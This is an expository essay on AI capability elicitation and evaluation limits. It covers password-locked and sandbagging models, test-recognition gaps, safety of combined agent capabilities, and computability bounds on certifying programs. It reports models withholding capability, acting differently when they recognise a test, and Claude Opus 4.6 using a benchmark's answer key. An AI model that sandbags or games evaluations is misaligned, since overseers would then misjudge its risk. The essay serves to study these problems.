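Recovery measures how much of the gap between a model's locked and password scores elicitation closes. A model that scores 0.25 when locked, 0.85 with the password and 0.79 after elicitation has a recovery of 90%. The edits recovered 94% to 101%, about the same as fine-tuning. But the method needs a few matched examples of the model performing honestly and holding back. Le and colleagues used the password to get the honest ones from the locked models, and an outside evaluator would need a substitute for it. The method also failed on circuit-broken models, where Niyigaba and colleagues had some success with fine-tuning.

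No procedure was best on every model in these experiments. An evaluator who used fine-tuning instead of prompting would have missed much of what the locked Mistral models could do.

### When elicitation puts a bound on risk

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?* comes from Redwood Research, a safety organisation where two of the 2024 experimenters worked. It argues that to bound risk, a developer must show that the model will do no better in use than it did in the evaluation. This is a universal claim, so a single example cannot establish it. The paper distinguishes two ways of arguing for it.

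In *human-bounding* elicitation, the developer uses a test team to stand in for the people who might misuse the model, and argues that the team is at least as capable as they are. Redwood Research's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and are probably more skilled. No team can stand in for the whole research community, so here too the developer has to keep retesting and remain able to restrict the model. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for the worst case before releasing the weights, it could not count on being able to restrict the model later.

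Comparing the size of the two groups is also a weak guide. Project Naptime's gain came from better scaffolding, which a small group of attackers could have thought of first.

*Generalization-bounding* elicitation concerns the model's own behaviour on untested inputs. A model might do badly in the evaluation but well in deployment because something in the deployment inputs triggers an ability it had withheld. To rule this out by fine-tuning, a developer has to show that the model also withholds the ability on the training tasks, that training penalizes the resulting underperformance, and that the penalty eliminates it.

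#### Whether the training tasks cover the problem

Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five chosen at random and tests on the other five. If the model holds back on only one task, there is a 50% chance that training leaves that task out. If it holds back on two, the chance that training leaves out both is $\frac{5}{10}\cdot\frac{4}{9} \approx 0.22$, and for three it is about 0.08. With enough tasks, any kind of withholding would appear in both halves.

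One of Taylor and colleagues' models withheld performance on just one task, and training it on other tasks brought almost no improvement on that one. Their other sandbagging model held back broadly, and training it on one task usually improved its performance on the rest. The 2024 experiment, in which training transferred well, also used models locked across all the subjects tested. Training on unrelated tasks is therefore much better evidence about broad sandbagging than about selective sandbagging.

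Redwood Research warns that the obvious remedy, training on the task of interest itself, may teach the model the task, so the test would no longer measure what the model could do before training.

#### Whether training punishes underperformance

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on demonstrations by reducing a loss, which for each demonstrated answer is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that answer. Suppose an underperforming model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10, but would give it 0.80 if it used its full capability. Using that capability would cut the loss from 2.30 to 0.22, so training on correct demonstrations penalizes underperformance.

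That stops being true when the model is better than its demonstrators. If they answer 60% of the questions correctly and the model could answer 90%, the model gets the lowest loss by copying their mistakes too, and a perfect copy scores 60%. The Llama-7B result is a mild version of this. The locked models did better than their demonstrator, probably because they could not copy all its errors, but training did not reward them for reaching their own best performance.

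Redwood Research points out that people can close some of this gap by working longer, such as by spending a week on an answer that takes an agent five minutes. But a model's best approach may be one that people wouldn't use. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, and might have done worse if they had worked like the experts.

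Reinforcement learning does not need a better demonstrator when success is easy to check, as in a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, where the model must find a hidden string. When people have to grade the answers, they must be able to recognise work better than their own. The claim that training penalises underperformance is therefore sound for many cyber tasks but doubtful for open-ended research or persuasion.

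#### Whether punished underperformance disappears

Redwood Research expects that fine-tuning will often recover a hidden capability, because holding back is a simple habit and training can remove simple habits with few examples. Successes with a single demonstration in 2024 and 2025 support this view. The locked Mistral models are evidence against it, at least for small numbers of examples. Reinforcement learning is less dependable than supervised fine-tuning. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that reinforcement learning failed to recover performance in some models trained to withhold it, while supervised fine-tuning on correct examples succeeded.

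Rare underperformance is also hard to train away. If a model underperforms on one training task in 1,000, correcting this barely changes the average loss, even though that task may be the dangerous one. Some abilities, such as learning on the job over a month, may not come directly from training, so further training might not bring them out either.

A developer does not have to recover all of a model's hidden capability if it keeps a safety margin between the measured capability and the level judged dangerous. Experiments with password-locked models can help set the margin's size, but it should reflect the runs that recover the least capability as well as the average. With a spread of 17 points between runs, a 5-point margin would offer little assurance.

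Researchers can tell that they have recovered all of a password-locked model's hidden capability only because they know its score with the password. They have no such score for a real model, and running more of these experiments would not provide one. Redwood Research notes that nobody can build a test around an ability that cannot be observed.

### Revealing a skill or teaching one

Conversely, a model may improve after fine-tuning because the training taught it something new. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can start from the same score, and that accuracy, loss curves and the number of examples used do not cleanly separate the two cases. The training method does not settle the question either. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*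 (2026), good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only strengthen what was already there.

Locked models are unusual because the password provides an independent check on what fine-tuning recovers. On the one task where Taylor and colleagues' selective sandbagger held back, the password raised its score by 13 percentage points and training on one demonstration raised it by about 35, a recovery of roughly 270% by the formula above. The lock cannot account for the extra 22 points, which may come from a new skill or from an old one that the password did not bring out.

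In noughts and crosses, the computer opponent always replied in the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in its one demonstration. Most models reached nearly 100%, which is evidence that they could learn a sequence of moves, but not that they had any hidden skill at the game.

Without a password, evaluators can estimate how much the training data could have taught the model. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model on 512 multiple-choice answers and tested it on about 3,000 other questions. The training answers contain only 128 bytes of information, far too little to hold the answers to the test questions, so most of that knowledge must already have been in the weights. Evaluators couldn't infer this after a long fine-tuning run on textbooks, which could have taught the model the answers. They can also give the same training to a comparable model that they trust.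 Taylor and colleagues' trusted model gained 10 points on one set of reasoning problems, so a similar gain in a suspect model could be explained without a hidden ability.

As with the knight's tour, a success after fine-tuning shows only what these weights can reach with this much training. Whether the training revealed the skill or taught it doesn't matter to anyone who can fine-tune the model. The resources required do matter, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* notes that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability. The distinction is important for a model that users can only prompt, because some prompt may bring out a skill that training revealed, while a skill that the evaluators taught is little evidence of what those users could obtain.

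### Behaviour in tests and in use

Even a model that holds nothing back in an evaluation may behave differently in deployment. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, give this gap a definition. Take one set of tasks and one behaviour, scored from 0 to 1. Let $P_T$ be the average score when the tasks come in test-like settings, and $P_D$ the average when they come in settings that resemble ordinary use. The Evaluation Differential is

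$$ED = P_T - P_D.$$

The definition does not require the model to be aware of anything. It asks only whether the setting changes the behaviour.

There is some evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a web-research benchmark, found the answer key and used it. They also cite Anthropic's finding of internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Anthropic did not measure whether the model's behaviour differed as a result. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, provide more direct evidence. When researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being in a test, it engaged in more covert behaviour.

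Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that a model's average misbehavior rate across test-like runs and ordinary use cannot reveal the differential, which is the test-like rate minus the ordinary-use rate. Suppose half the runs are test-like and half resemble ordinary use. Model A misbehaves in every test-like run and never otherwise. Model B misbehaves half the time in both. Model C misbehaves in every ordinary-use run and never otherwise. All three average 0.5, but their differentials are 1, 0 and −1. More runs would make the average more precise but would not distinguish the models.

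The proof applies to pooled scores. Evaluators who keep the two kinds of run separate can estimate the difference. But tests alone give only $P_T$, and evaluators can't infer $P_D$ from it without a further assumption.

How much this matters depends on the claim. An existential claim still holds if the success was real, so runs in which Claude used the answer key don't count. A claim about how often something happens in use becomes weaker. A claim that a rate stays below a limit can be false. In Vishwarupe and colleagues' example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the limit is 10%. If the differential is −0.20, the rate in use is $0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25$, well over the limit. Redwood Research's requirement for a bound has the same form. The differential for a dangerous capability must not be negative, which means the test must bring out at least as much of the capability as deployment will.

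Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the gap by replaying test tasks in settings built to look like ordinary use, and withdrawing or narrowing any safety claim that does not hold up. This depends on how convincing the settings are to the model, which may detect features that people miss. Replays can also miss behaviour that depends on a rare trigger, and there are formal limits on detecting such behaviour. Some tasks, such as competition-style benchmarks, exist only as tests and have no ordinary setting to compare with, so Vishwarupe and colleagues would leave the gap undetermined for them.

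## The Łoś–Tarski theorem: which statements stay true when a structure grows

The opening section proved that "some procedure succeeds" stays true when evaluators add procedures, while "every procedure fails" may not. Real findings are often more complicated, such as "one prompt solves every task in the suite" or "the model beats every existing tool". In the mid-1950s, the logicians Jerzy Łoś and Alfred Tarski proved a theorem that lets us sort such claims by their wording.

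### Structures and sentences

A structure is a collection of elements together with relations among them. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, treat sets of empirical data as structures and think of each relation as a complete set of yes-or-no answers to one question about the elements. Elicitation results fit this description. Suppose the elements are two procedures and two tasks from the chess example, and the question is whether a procedure gets the model to solve a task:

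| | Tour of a 5-by-5 board | Tour of an 8-by-8 board |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | yes | no |
| Move-testing program | yes | yes |

Deleting a row or column while keeping the other answers gives a substructure. Adding rows or columns without changing the old answers gives an extension.

A first-order sentence describes a structure using its relations, the words "and", "or" and "not", and the quantifiers "for some element" ($\exists$) and "for every element" ($\forall$). It is existential if it has the form

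$$\exists x_1 \dots \exists x_n\ \Phi(x_1,\dots,x_n),$$

where $\Phi$ contains no quantifiers, and universal if it has the same form with $\forall$ throughout. "At least three procedures succeed" is existential, because it asks for three different elements. "Most procedures fail" is not first-order at all, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The theorem has two halves:

- A first-order sentence stays true in every extension exactly when it is equivalent to an existential sentence.
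- A first-order sentence stays true in every substructure exactly when it is equivalent to a universal sentence.

### Why it holds

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. If an existential sentence is true, some elements $a_1,\dots,a_n$ satisfy $\Phi$. Any extension still contains these elements, and they still satisfy $\Phi$ because it depends only on facts about them that the extension doesn't change. $\Phi$ may include negations, so "one procedure solves the 8-by-8 board and another fails on it" also stays true. A universal sentence that is true in a structure is true in every substructure, because a counterexample in the substructure would also be a counterexample in the larger structure.

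The other direction is harder to prove. *Finite and Algorithmic Model Theory* (Bednarczyk, 2022) proves it with the compactness theorem. By this theorem, a set of first-order sentences can all be true together if the sentences in every finite subset can. Suppose that whenever a sentence $\varphi$ is true in a structure, it stays true in every substructure.

1. Collect all the universal sentences that follow from $\varphi$, and take any structure $A$ in which they are all true. The aim is to show that $\varphi$ is true in $A$ as well.
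2. Give every element of $A$ a name, and list every quantifier-free fact about the named elements.
3. This list is compatible with $\varphi$. Otherwise, by compactness, $\varphi$ would contradict finitely many of the facts, which "and" joins into one fact $\xi(a_1,\dots,a_n)$. Since $\varphi$ does not mention the names, it would imply that no elements at all satisfy $\xi$. That is a universal consequence of $\varphi$, so it would be true in $A$, where $a_1,\dots,a_n$ do satisfy $\xi$.
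4. Some structure therefore satisfies both $\varphi$ and the list. It contains a copy of $A$ as a substructure, so $\varphi$ is true in $A$.

The universal consequences of $\varphi$ therefore imply $\varphi$. By compactness, finitely many of them suffice to imply $\varphi$, and their conjunction is equivalent to a single universal sentence. The half about extensions follows by applying this result to the negation of $\varphi$.

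The hard direction of the theorem implies that if a claim is not equivalent to an existential sentence, there is a structure in which it is true and an extension of that structure in which it is false. Rewording such a claim therefore cannot ensure that it stays true when a structure grows.

### What changes when everything is finite

That structure may be infinite, whereas evaluators have only finitely many procedures and tasks. Scott and Suppes conjectured in 1958 that the theorem would still hold for finite structures alone, and William Tait refuted this a year later, according to *The umbilical cord of finite model theory* (Gurevich, 2023). The easy direction still holds, but the proof of the other direction breaks down because compactness fails.

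Dawar and Sankaran (2020), in *Extension Preservation in the Finite and Prefix Classes of First Order Logic*, give a version of Tait's counterexample. Picture elements in a line, with links between some pairs and a mark on some pairs of endpoints. The sentence is true if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The elements do not form a line.
- Some link joins two elements that are not immediate neighbours in the right order.
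- An unbroken chain of links connects some marked pair of endpoints.

The first two conditions are existential, so they persist. Suppose the third holds and we add an element. If the new element does not fit into the line, the first condition becomes true. If it lands outside the chain, the chain remains unbroken. If it lands inside, it separates two linked neighbours, so the second condition becomes true. The sentence therefore persists in finite structures.

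But no existential sentence is equivalent to it. Suppose one with $n$ variables were. Take a line of $n+1$ elements in which all neighbours are linked and only the two ends are marked. At most $n$ elements witness the existential sentence, so at least one is left over. Deleting a link that touches this element changes no fact about the witnesses, so the existential sentence is still true. But the chain is now broken, so the original sentence is false.

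In an infinite line, a new element can break the chain without separating two neighbours. If the line runs 0, 1, 2, … and then …, −2, −1, the new element can go between the non-negative numbers and the negative ones. All the old links still join neighbours, but the new element has no links.

Dawar and Sankaran prove that the theorem still fails for finite structures when more complicated sentences are allowed, because for any fixed number of alternations between "some" and "every", some persistent claim about finite structures cannot be expressed without more. According to *A Generalization of the Łoś-Tarski Preservation Theorem* (2018), the theorem holds for certain restricted classes, such as suitable classes of acyclic structures. *Preservation Theorems in Semiring Semantics* (2026) replaces true and false with other scales of values, and the extension half then holds for finite structures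 on some scales but not on others.

Evaluators can therefore ensure that a claim persists by wording it existentially. Some claims worded in other ways also persist, but they are contrived. For an ordinary finding that is not worded existentially, it is usually easy to name an addition that would make it false.

### The wording of findings

The table applies this reasoning to typical claims about evaluations. Its entries are inferences from the Łoś–Tarski theorem, a result in pure logic.

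| Claim | Quantifiers | If evaluators add procedures | If they add tasks or tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some procedure succeeds on this task | $\exists$ procedure | Stays true | Stays true |
| Every procedure fails on this task | $\forall$ procedure | May become false | Stays true |
| One procedure succeeds on every task of this kind | $\exists$ procedure $\forall$ task | Stays true | May become false |
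| Each task has some procedure that succeeds on it | $\forall$ task $\exists$ procedure | Stays true | May become false |
| Some procedure makes the model beat every existing tool | $\exists$ procedure $\forall$ tool | Stays true | May become false |
| For every procedure, some existing tool does at least as well | $\forall$ procedure $\exists$ tool | May become false | Stays true |

In the chess example, the move-testing program succeeds on every task. If someone adds the task of finding a knight's tour of a 4-by-4 board, the program no longer succeeds on every task, because no such tour exists, but it still succeeds on the 8-by-8 board. Similarly, if a model has completed one cyber range, that stays true when the institute builds another, but the claim that the model can complete every range the institute has then needs new evidence.

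Comparative claims matter because Shah and colleagues define a capability threshold by how much a model adds to existing tools. The finding that a model beats every existing tool can become false when somebody releases a better tool, even if the model hasn't changed. A new tool can't falsify the reassuring claim that some existing tool does at least as well as the model, but a new elicitation procedure can. A developer that relies on the reassuring claim therefore has to keep improving its elicitation, while one that reports a dangerous advantage has to keep its list of tools up to date. A claim that names the tools and the date, such as "The model beat these four tools in May", stays true when new tools appear, though it may no longer show whether the model meets the threshold.

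The theorem assumes that old answers do not change, which fails if an old procedure solves another task when an evaluator gives it more tokens. *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (2025) calls a sentence upward monotone in a relation if it stays true when that relation gains "yes" answers and everything else stays the same. Roger Lyndon proved that these are the sentences that can be written without putting the relation under a "not". "One procedure succeeds on every task" therefore stays true under a larger token budget, but "the plain request fails where the program succeeds" may not. Gurevich and Miklós Ajtai proved that Lyndon's theorem also fails for finite structures, though sentences written this way are still upward monotone. If each budget is part of the procedure, as in the opening section, a longer run counts as a new element and the old answers do not change.

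### What is established and what is merely not refuted

The claims so far are true or false of a structure, whether or not anyone knows it. Saul Kripke's models of intuitionistic logic instead describe what people have established at each stage of an inquiry. Zenger (2025), in *Intuitionistic Dynamic Logic*, explains these models in terms of information states. Each state contains the propositions that the available information supports, and later states keep all of these and may add more. A proposition missing from a state is unsupported there, but not necessarily false.

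Write $w \Vdash A$ for "state $w$ establishes $A$", and $v \ge w$ for "$v$ is $w$ or a later state". The rule for "if $A$ then $B$" looks ahead. A state establishes it if every state from then on that establishes $A$ also establishes $B$. "Not $A$" means that $A$ leads to a contradiction, and since no state establishes a contradiction,

$$w \Vdash \neg A \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \text{no } v \ge w \text{ has } v \Vdash A.$$

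If a state establishes a statement, all later states establish it too. Sato (2026), in *Intuitionistic and Constructive Modal Logics for Classical Modal Logicians*, calls this property persistency. Basic propositions have it by definition, and statements built with "and" or "or" have it because their parts do. Statements built with "if … then" or "not" have it because the rules for these connectives already cover all later states.

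Suppose $A$ is "some procedure gets a valid tour of this board from the model", and 100 attempts have failed. The current state does not establish $A$, and it need not establish $\neg A$ either. The record of failures could look the same for an 8-by-8 board as for a 4-by-4 board. A later state may contain a tour of the 8-by-8 board, which would establish $A$, but a short proof that the 4-by-4 board has no tour establishes $\neg A$ for that board.

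"We have not established $A$" can therefore become false at any later state, but "we have established that no later state will contain $A$" stays true once it is true. A certificate has to support the second statement, so a failed search, which supports only the first, is not enough. Whether a general method could decide between the two for every program is a question of computability.

$\neg A$ persists here, even though universal claims do not persist as a structure grows. The reason depends on whether the set of procedures can grow. If it is fixed, later states only add information about it, so a correct proof that all the procedures fail remains correct. If later states can add procedures, $\neg A$ already covers those too, so proving that today's procedures fail does not establish it.

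Kripke's models also assume that nobody ever withdraws information. Evaluators sometimes do, for example when they find that the model looked up the answer in a run they had counted as a witness. Zenger uses a second relation between states for updates that revise or discard information. A statement that persists along the original ordering can still fail after such an update.

### Safe parts that are unsafe together

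If every procedure in one set fails and every procedure in another set fails, then every procedure in their union fails, so two safety claims of this kind can be joined. Joining them is not enough if someone can combine a procedure from each set, because the combination is a new procedure that belongs to neither set.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models such combinations for AI agents. Each rule in the model has the form "whoever has all of these capabilities also gets that one", where a capability might be a tool, a service or a skill. The closure of a set $A$, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$, is everything obtainable from $A$ by applying the rules repeatedly. If $F$ is the set of forbidden capabilities, $A$ is safe when

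$$\mathrm{cl}(A) \cap F = \varnothing.$$

The smallest example has three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $f$, where $f$ is forbidden and the only rule is that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together give $f$. An agent with only $u_1$ can't apply the rule, so its closure is $\{u_1\}$, which is safe. The same holds for an agent with only $u_2$. Together the two agents have the closure $\{u_1, u_2, f\}$, which is unsafe. For instance, $u_1$ might be access to confidential files, $u_2$ the ability to send messages outside the company, and $f$ the ability to leak the files.

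The failure requires a rule with more than one precondition. If every rule had only one, each new capability would trace back through a chain of rules to a single starting capability, and whichever of the two agents had that starting capability could have reached the new one alone. Spera acknowledges that the mathematical observation is not new and that security researchers have long studied how attackers combine privileges. The paper's contribution is to apply the observation to AI agents.

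A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one of its members is removed. In the example, the minimal unsafe sets are $\{u_1,u_2\}$ and $\{f\}$. Adding capabilities never shrinks the closure, so an unsafe set stays unsafe as it grows. Spera proves that a group of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities contain a minimal unsafe set. Such a set, together with the rules that lead from it to $f$, is a witness in the sense of the opening section.

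Checking every pair of agents isn't enough either. Suppose $a$ and $b$ together give $c$, and $c$ and $d$ together give the forbidden $f$. One agent has $a$, another has $b$, and a third has $d$. The pair with $a$ and $b$ can obtain $c$ but lacks $d$, and neither of the other pairs can apply any rule. All three agents together can obtain $f$, so $\{a,b,d\}$ is a minimal unsafe set of size three. An evaluator with ten tools would have 1,023 non-empty combinations to test. If the rules are known, these tests are unnecessary, because computing the closure of any given combination once shows whether it can produce $f$.

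Rules with several preconditions seem to be common. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded or planned sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks (47.4% in one and 36.5% in the other). Most such rules are as harmless as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight, so these figures don't measure how often dangerous combinations occur. An automated rule identified many of the dependencies, and two people checked only a sample of its labels.

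The model's main limitation is that someone has to list the rules. If evaluators don't know that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together give $f$, the computed closure will be too small and the set will look safe. Testing each tool on its own can't reveal the missing rule, and neither can a proof from the incomplete list. A certificate based on this method must therefore state the rules it assumes, and someone must repeat the computation whenever a new tool or a newly discovered combination adds a rule.

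## The gatekeeper theorem: what checkable evidence can confirm about a program

Spera's method always gives an answer because it works from a finite list of rules, and applying them repeatedly soon yields nothing new. Programs are harder to judge because, although a program's text is finite, nobody can say in general how long it will run or what it will do after its millionth step. The Kripke models did not settle whether a general method could determine, for every program, whether it will ever do something forbidden. Alan Turing's work on computability implies that no such method exists, and a 2026 paper works out what a gatekeeper for AI-written programs can still confirm.

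### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever. The halting problem asks for a method that takes any program and any input and correctly answers, in finite time, whether the program will stop on that input. Turing proved that there is none. The proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* sets out, supposes that such a method exists as a program $H$ and derives a contradiction:

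1. Write a program $G$ that takes the text of any program as its input and uses $H$ to find out whether that program stops when given its own text.
2. If the answer is that it stops, $G$ runs forever. If the answer is that it doesn't, $G$ stops.
3. Run $G$ on its own text. If $G$ stops, $H$ must have answered that it doesn't, and if $G$ runs forever, $H$ must have answered that it stops. $H$ is wrong in both cases.

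Running a program can confirm that it stops, but not that it runs forever, because a program still running after a year might stop at the next step.

A class of programs is *confirmable* if some procedure eventually accepts every member and never accepts a non-member, though it may run forever on a non-member. A class is *decidable* if some procedure always finishes with the right answer. Emil Post showed in 1944 that a class is decidable exactly when both the class and its complement are confirmable, because you can alternate between the two confirming procedures until one accepts. The class of programs that stop is confirmable but not decidable, so the class of programs that run forever is not confirmable.

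### $\Sigma_1$ and $\Pi_1$ statements

Logicians describe this asymmetry by the form of a statement. Let $R(n,y)$ be a condition that a program can check in finite time. A statement about $n$ is $\Sigma_1$ if it has the form on the left, and $\Pi_1$ if it has the form on the right:

$$\exists y\ R(n,y) \qquad\qquad \forall y\ R(n,y)$$

"Program $n$ stops" is $\Sigma_1$ because it means that the program has stopped after some number of steps $y$, and running it for $y$ steps checks this. This $y$ is a witness in the sense of the opening section. The negation of a $\Sigma_1$ statement is a $\Pi_1$ statement. The confirmable classes are exactly those that $\Sigma_1$ statements define, since a procedure can try $y = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ until one passes the check.

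The claim that some input, after some number of steps, leads an agent to a forbidden act is therefore $\Sigma_1$, and the claim that no input ever does is $\Pi_1$. If the inputs and the number of steps are both bounded, a finite check can settle either claim, though it may take a very long time.

### The theorems of Rice and Rice–Shapiro

The halting problem matters for safety because the same obstacle affects many other properties of programs. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that a property is undecidable whenever it depends only on what a program computes and some programs have it but others don't.

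Suppose a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property (if it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property), and let $a$ be a program that has it. Given any computation, we can write a new program that first runs that computation and then behaves like $a$. If the computation stops, the new program computes the same thing as $a$ and has the property. If the computation never stops, the new program runs forever on every input and lacks the property. A method for deciding the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

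Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines. It also does not settle which properties are confirmable, but the Rice–Shapiro theorem does. A property of computable functions is confirmable only if a function has it exactly when some finite collection of the function's input–output pairs has it. "Returns 7 on input 3" meets this condition. "Returns an answer on every input" does not, and neither does its opposite, "fails to return an answer on at least one input."

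According to *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015), the properties that one can confirm from a program's code are exactly those that one can confirm by querying the function it computes. Reading the code may still make an individual program much easier to judge, but it doesn't add any property that one could confirm for every program that has it.

### A gatekeeper with two rulebooks

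*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies these ideas to a gatekeeper that reads each program an AI assistant submits and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper knows the rules and has unlimited time. It has one rulebook for programs to admit and another for programs to refuse, and every verdict needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in finite time. For example, the certificate that a program breaks a prohibition is the number of steps after which it does so, and the gatekeeper checks it by running the program for that many steps. The programs that such a rulebook covers form a confirmable class, because the gatekeeper can try all possible certificates one after another.

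Pérez-Acle considers three requirements. Let $B(p,t)$ mean that program $p$ performs the forbidden operation within $t$ steps, and let $A(p,n,t)$ mean that it answers input $n$ within $t$ steps. $\mathrm{Out}(p,h)$ is everything $p$ publishes when a secret bit is $h$. The last two columns show whether the gatekeeper could eventually confirm every violation or every case of compliance.

| Requirement | Formula | Violations | Compliance |
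|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: never perform the forbidden operation | $\forall t\ \neg B(p,t)$ | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same thing whatever the secret is | $\mathrm{Out}(p,0)=\mathrm{Out}(p,1)$ | No | No |
| Responsiveness: eventually answer every input | $\forall n\,\exists t\ A(p,n,t)$ | No | No |

The gatekeeper can confirm every violation of a prohibition by running the program until the violation happens. To show that it can't confirm every case of compliance, Pérez-Acle uses a construction from a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues:

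1. Take any puzzle that a computer can search for a solution to, where the search stops if it finds one and otherwise goes on forever.
2. Write a program that carries out the search without any visible action and performs the forbidden operation if the search succeeds.
3. If the puzzle has a solution, this program eventually breaks the prohibition. If it has none, the program searches forever and is safe.
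4. A certificate that the program is safe would therefore also certify that the search never ends.

No rulebook can have a certificate for every safe program. If one did, the gatekeeper could confirm every search that runs forever, which is impossible because the halting problem is undecidable.

Pérez-Acle's example is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. The conjecture was still open when the paper appeared, although earlier computations had found no counterexample below $4 \times 10^{18}$. The program is short and easy to read, but it is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. It passed all of Pérez-Acle's tests, which ran for up to a million steps. A control program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million,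 failed the same kind of test at step 1,001.

### Why confidentiality and responsiveness fail on both sides

For the other two requirements, Pérez-Acle builds a puzzle program for each side. In every row of this table, the program belongs to the class in the first column exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a procedure that confirmed membership in the class would again confirm that a search never ends.

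| Class | Program | If the puzzle has no solution | If it has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the secret | Searches, then publishes the secret bit | Publishes nothing | Leaks the secret |
| Leaks the secret | If the secret is 0, publishes 0 at once; if it is 1, searches first and then publishes 0 | Publishes 0 in one case and nothing in the other | Publishes 0 in both cases |
| Answers every input | On input $n$, searches for $n$ steps, then answers unless it has found a solution | Always answers | Stops answering once $n$ is large enough |
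| Leaves some input unanswered | Searches, then answers | Never answers | Always answers |

The second row depends on what the observer can see. Pérez-Acle assumes an observer with no clock, who cannot tell a stopped program from a slow one. An observer who recorded the time of each publication could confirm a leak, because at some moment one run would have published something that the other had not. But under that stricter standard, a program that published the same report at two different speeds would also count as leaking.

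Responsiveness has the form "for every input there is a time", which is more complicated than a prohibition's "at every time", and Pérez-Acle proves that the extra complexity is unavoidable. Confidentiality is as hard to decide as responsiveness. A device that solved the halting problem could decide whether any given program satisfies a prohibition, but it could not decide responsiveness or confidentiality for every program.

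### What a finite record can settle

One theorem explains all three results. Call a *record* a finite list of the visible events in a program's runs on finitely many inputs. Pérez-Acle proves that a class $C$ of programs, defined by visible behaviour, is confirmable exactly when there is a list $\mathcal{B}$ of records, which a computer can generate, such that

$$C = \{p : \text{the behaviour of } p \text{ begins with some record in } \mathcal{B}\}.$$

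If such a list exists, a procedure can run the program on the inputs in each record and accept the program when its behaviour matches a record. The harder part is showing that every confirmable class has such a list.

A confirmable class must be closed under adding behaviour. This means that if it contains $p$, and $q$ visibly does everything $p$ does, in the same order, and possibly more, then it must also contain $q$. If it didn't, one could write a program, for any puzzle, that behaves like $p$ while secretly searching for a solution, and continues as $q$ if it finds one. The switch is always possible because $q$ starts with everything $p$ has done so far. The program looks exactly like $q$ if the puzzle has a solution and exactly like $p$ otherwise, so it belongs to the class only if there is no solution. Confirming that it belongs would again confirm that a search never ends.

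Adding the forbidden operation to a safe program makes it unsafe, so the class of safe programs fails this condition. The class of unsafe programs meets it, because a program cannot undo a violation. Existential sentences satisfy a similar condition, since they stay true when a structure grows.

A finite record of a program's behaviour must also be enough to establish that it belongs to the class. If some member $p$ belonged only because of its behaviour on infinitely many inputs, one could write a program that, on input $n$, spends $n$ steps searching for a solution to a puzzle, then gives no answer if it has found one and otherwise does what $p$ does. If the puzzle has a solution, this program reproduces only a finite part of $p$'s behaviour, so it falls outside the class. If there is no solution, it behaves exactly like $p$ and belongs to the class. The class of programs that answer every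 input does not meet this requirement, because a finite record covers only finitely many inputs.

Under these conditions, every program's behaviour extends that of a silent program, one that never does anything visible. So if a rule about visible behaviour permits some programs and forbids others, the group that includes the silent program is never confirmable.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, had drawn a similar line for single executions. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states $\sigma$ and a property as a set of executions. A property $P$ is a *safety property* if every execution that violates it does so at some finite point, after which no continuation can repair the damage:

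$$\sigma \notin P \ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states and $\beta$ is any continuation. A *liveness property*, such as "the program eventually stops", is one that no finite beginning can rule out. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

A finite beginning of a run is enough to refute a safety property, just as a finite record is enough to establish membership of a confirmable class. Violations of a safety property are therefore confirmable if a computer can list the beginnings that violate it. The main difference is that Pérez-Acle judges a program by its runs on all inputs. A single record can confirm the liveness property "this run eventually produces an answer", but confirming that "every input eventually gets an answer" would take infinitely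 many records. Adding a deadline makes this a safety property, because a run that passes the deadline without an answer has permanently violated it. The gatekeeper could then confirm violations, but still not compliance on infinitely many inputs.

### Programs written against the checker

After any finite number of missing safe programs are added to the rulebook, it still covers only a confirmable class and leaves out infinitely many safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one of these omitted programs for any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program. The program contains the rulebook's checking procedure and a copy of its own text, which Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees is possible. It searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Finding one would mean that the rulebook had certified an unsafe program, which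 it never does, so the program searches forever and is safe but uncertified.

This program can be short. Pérez-Acle built one for each of four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and each program needed fewer than 950 characters in addition to the checker's own text.

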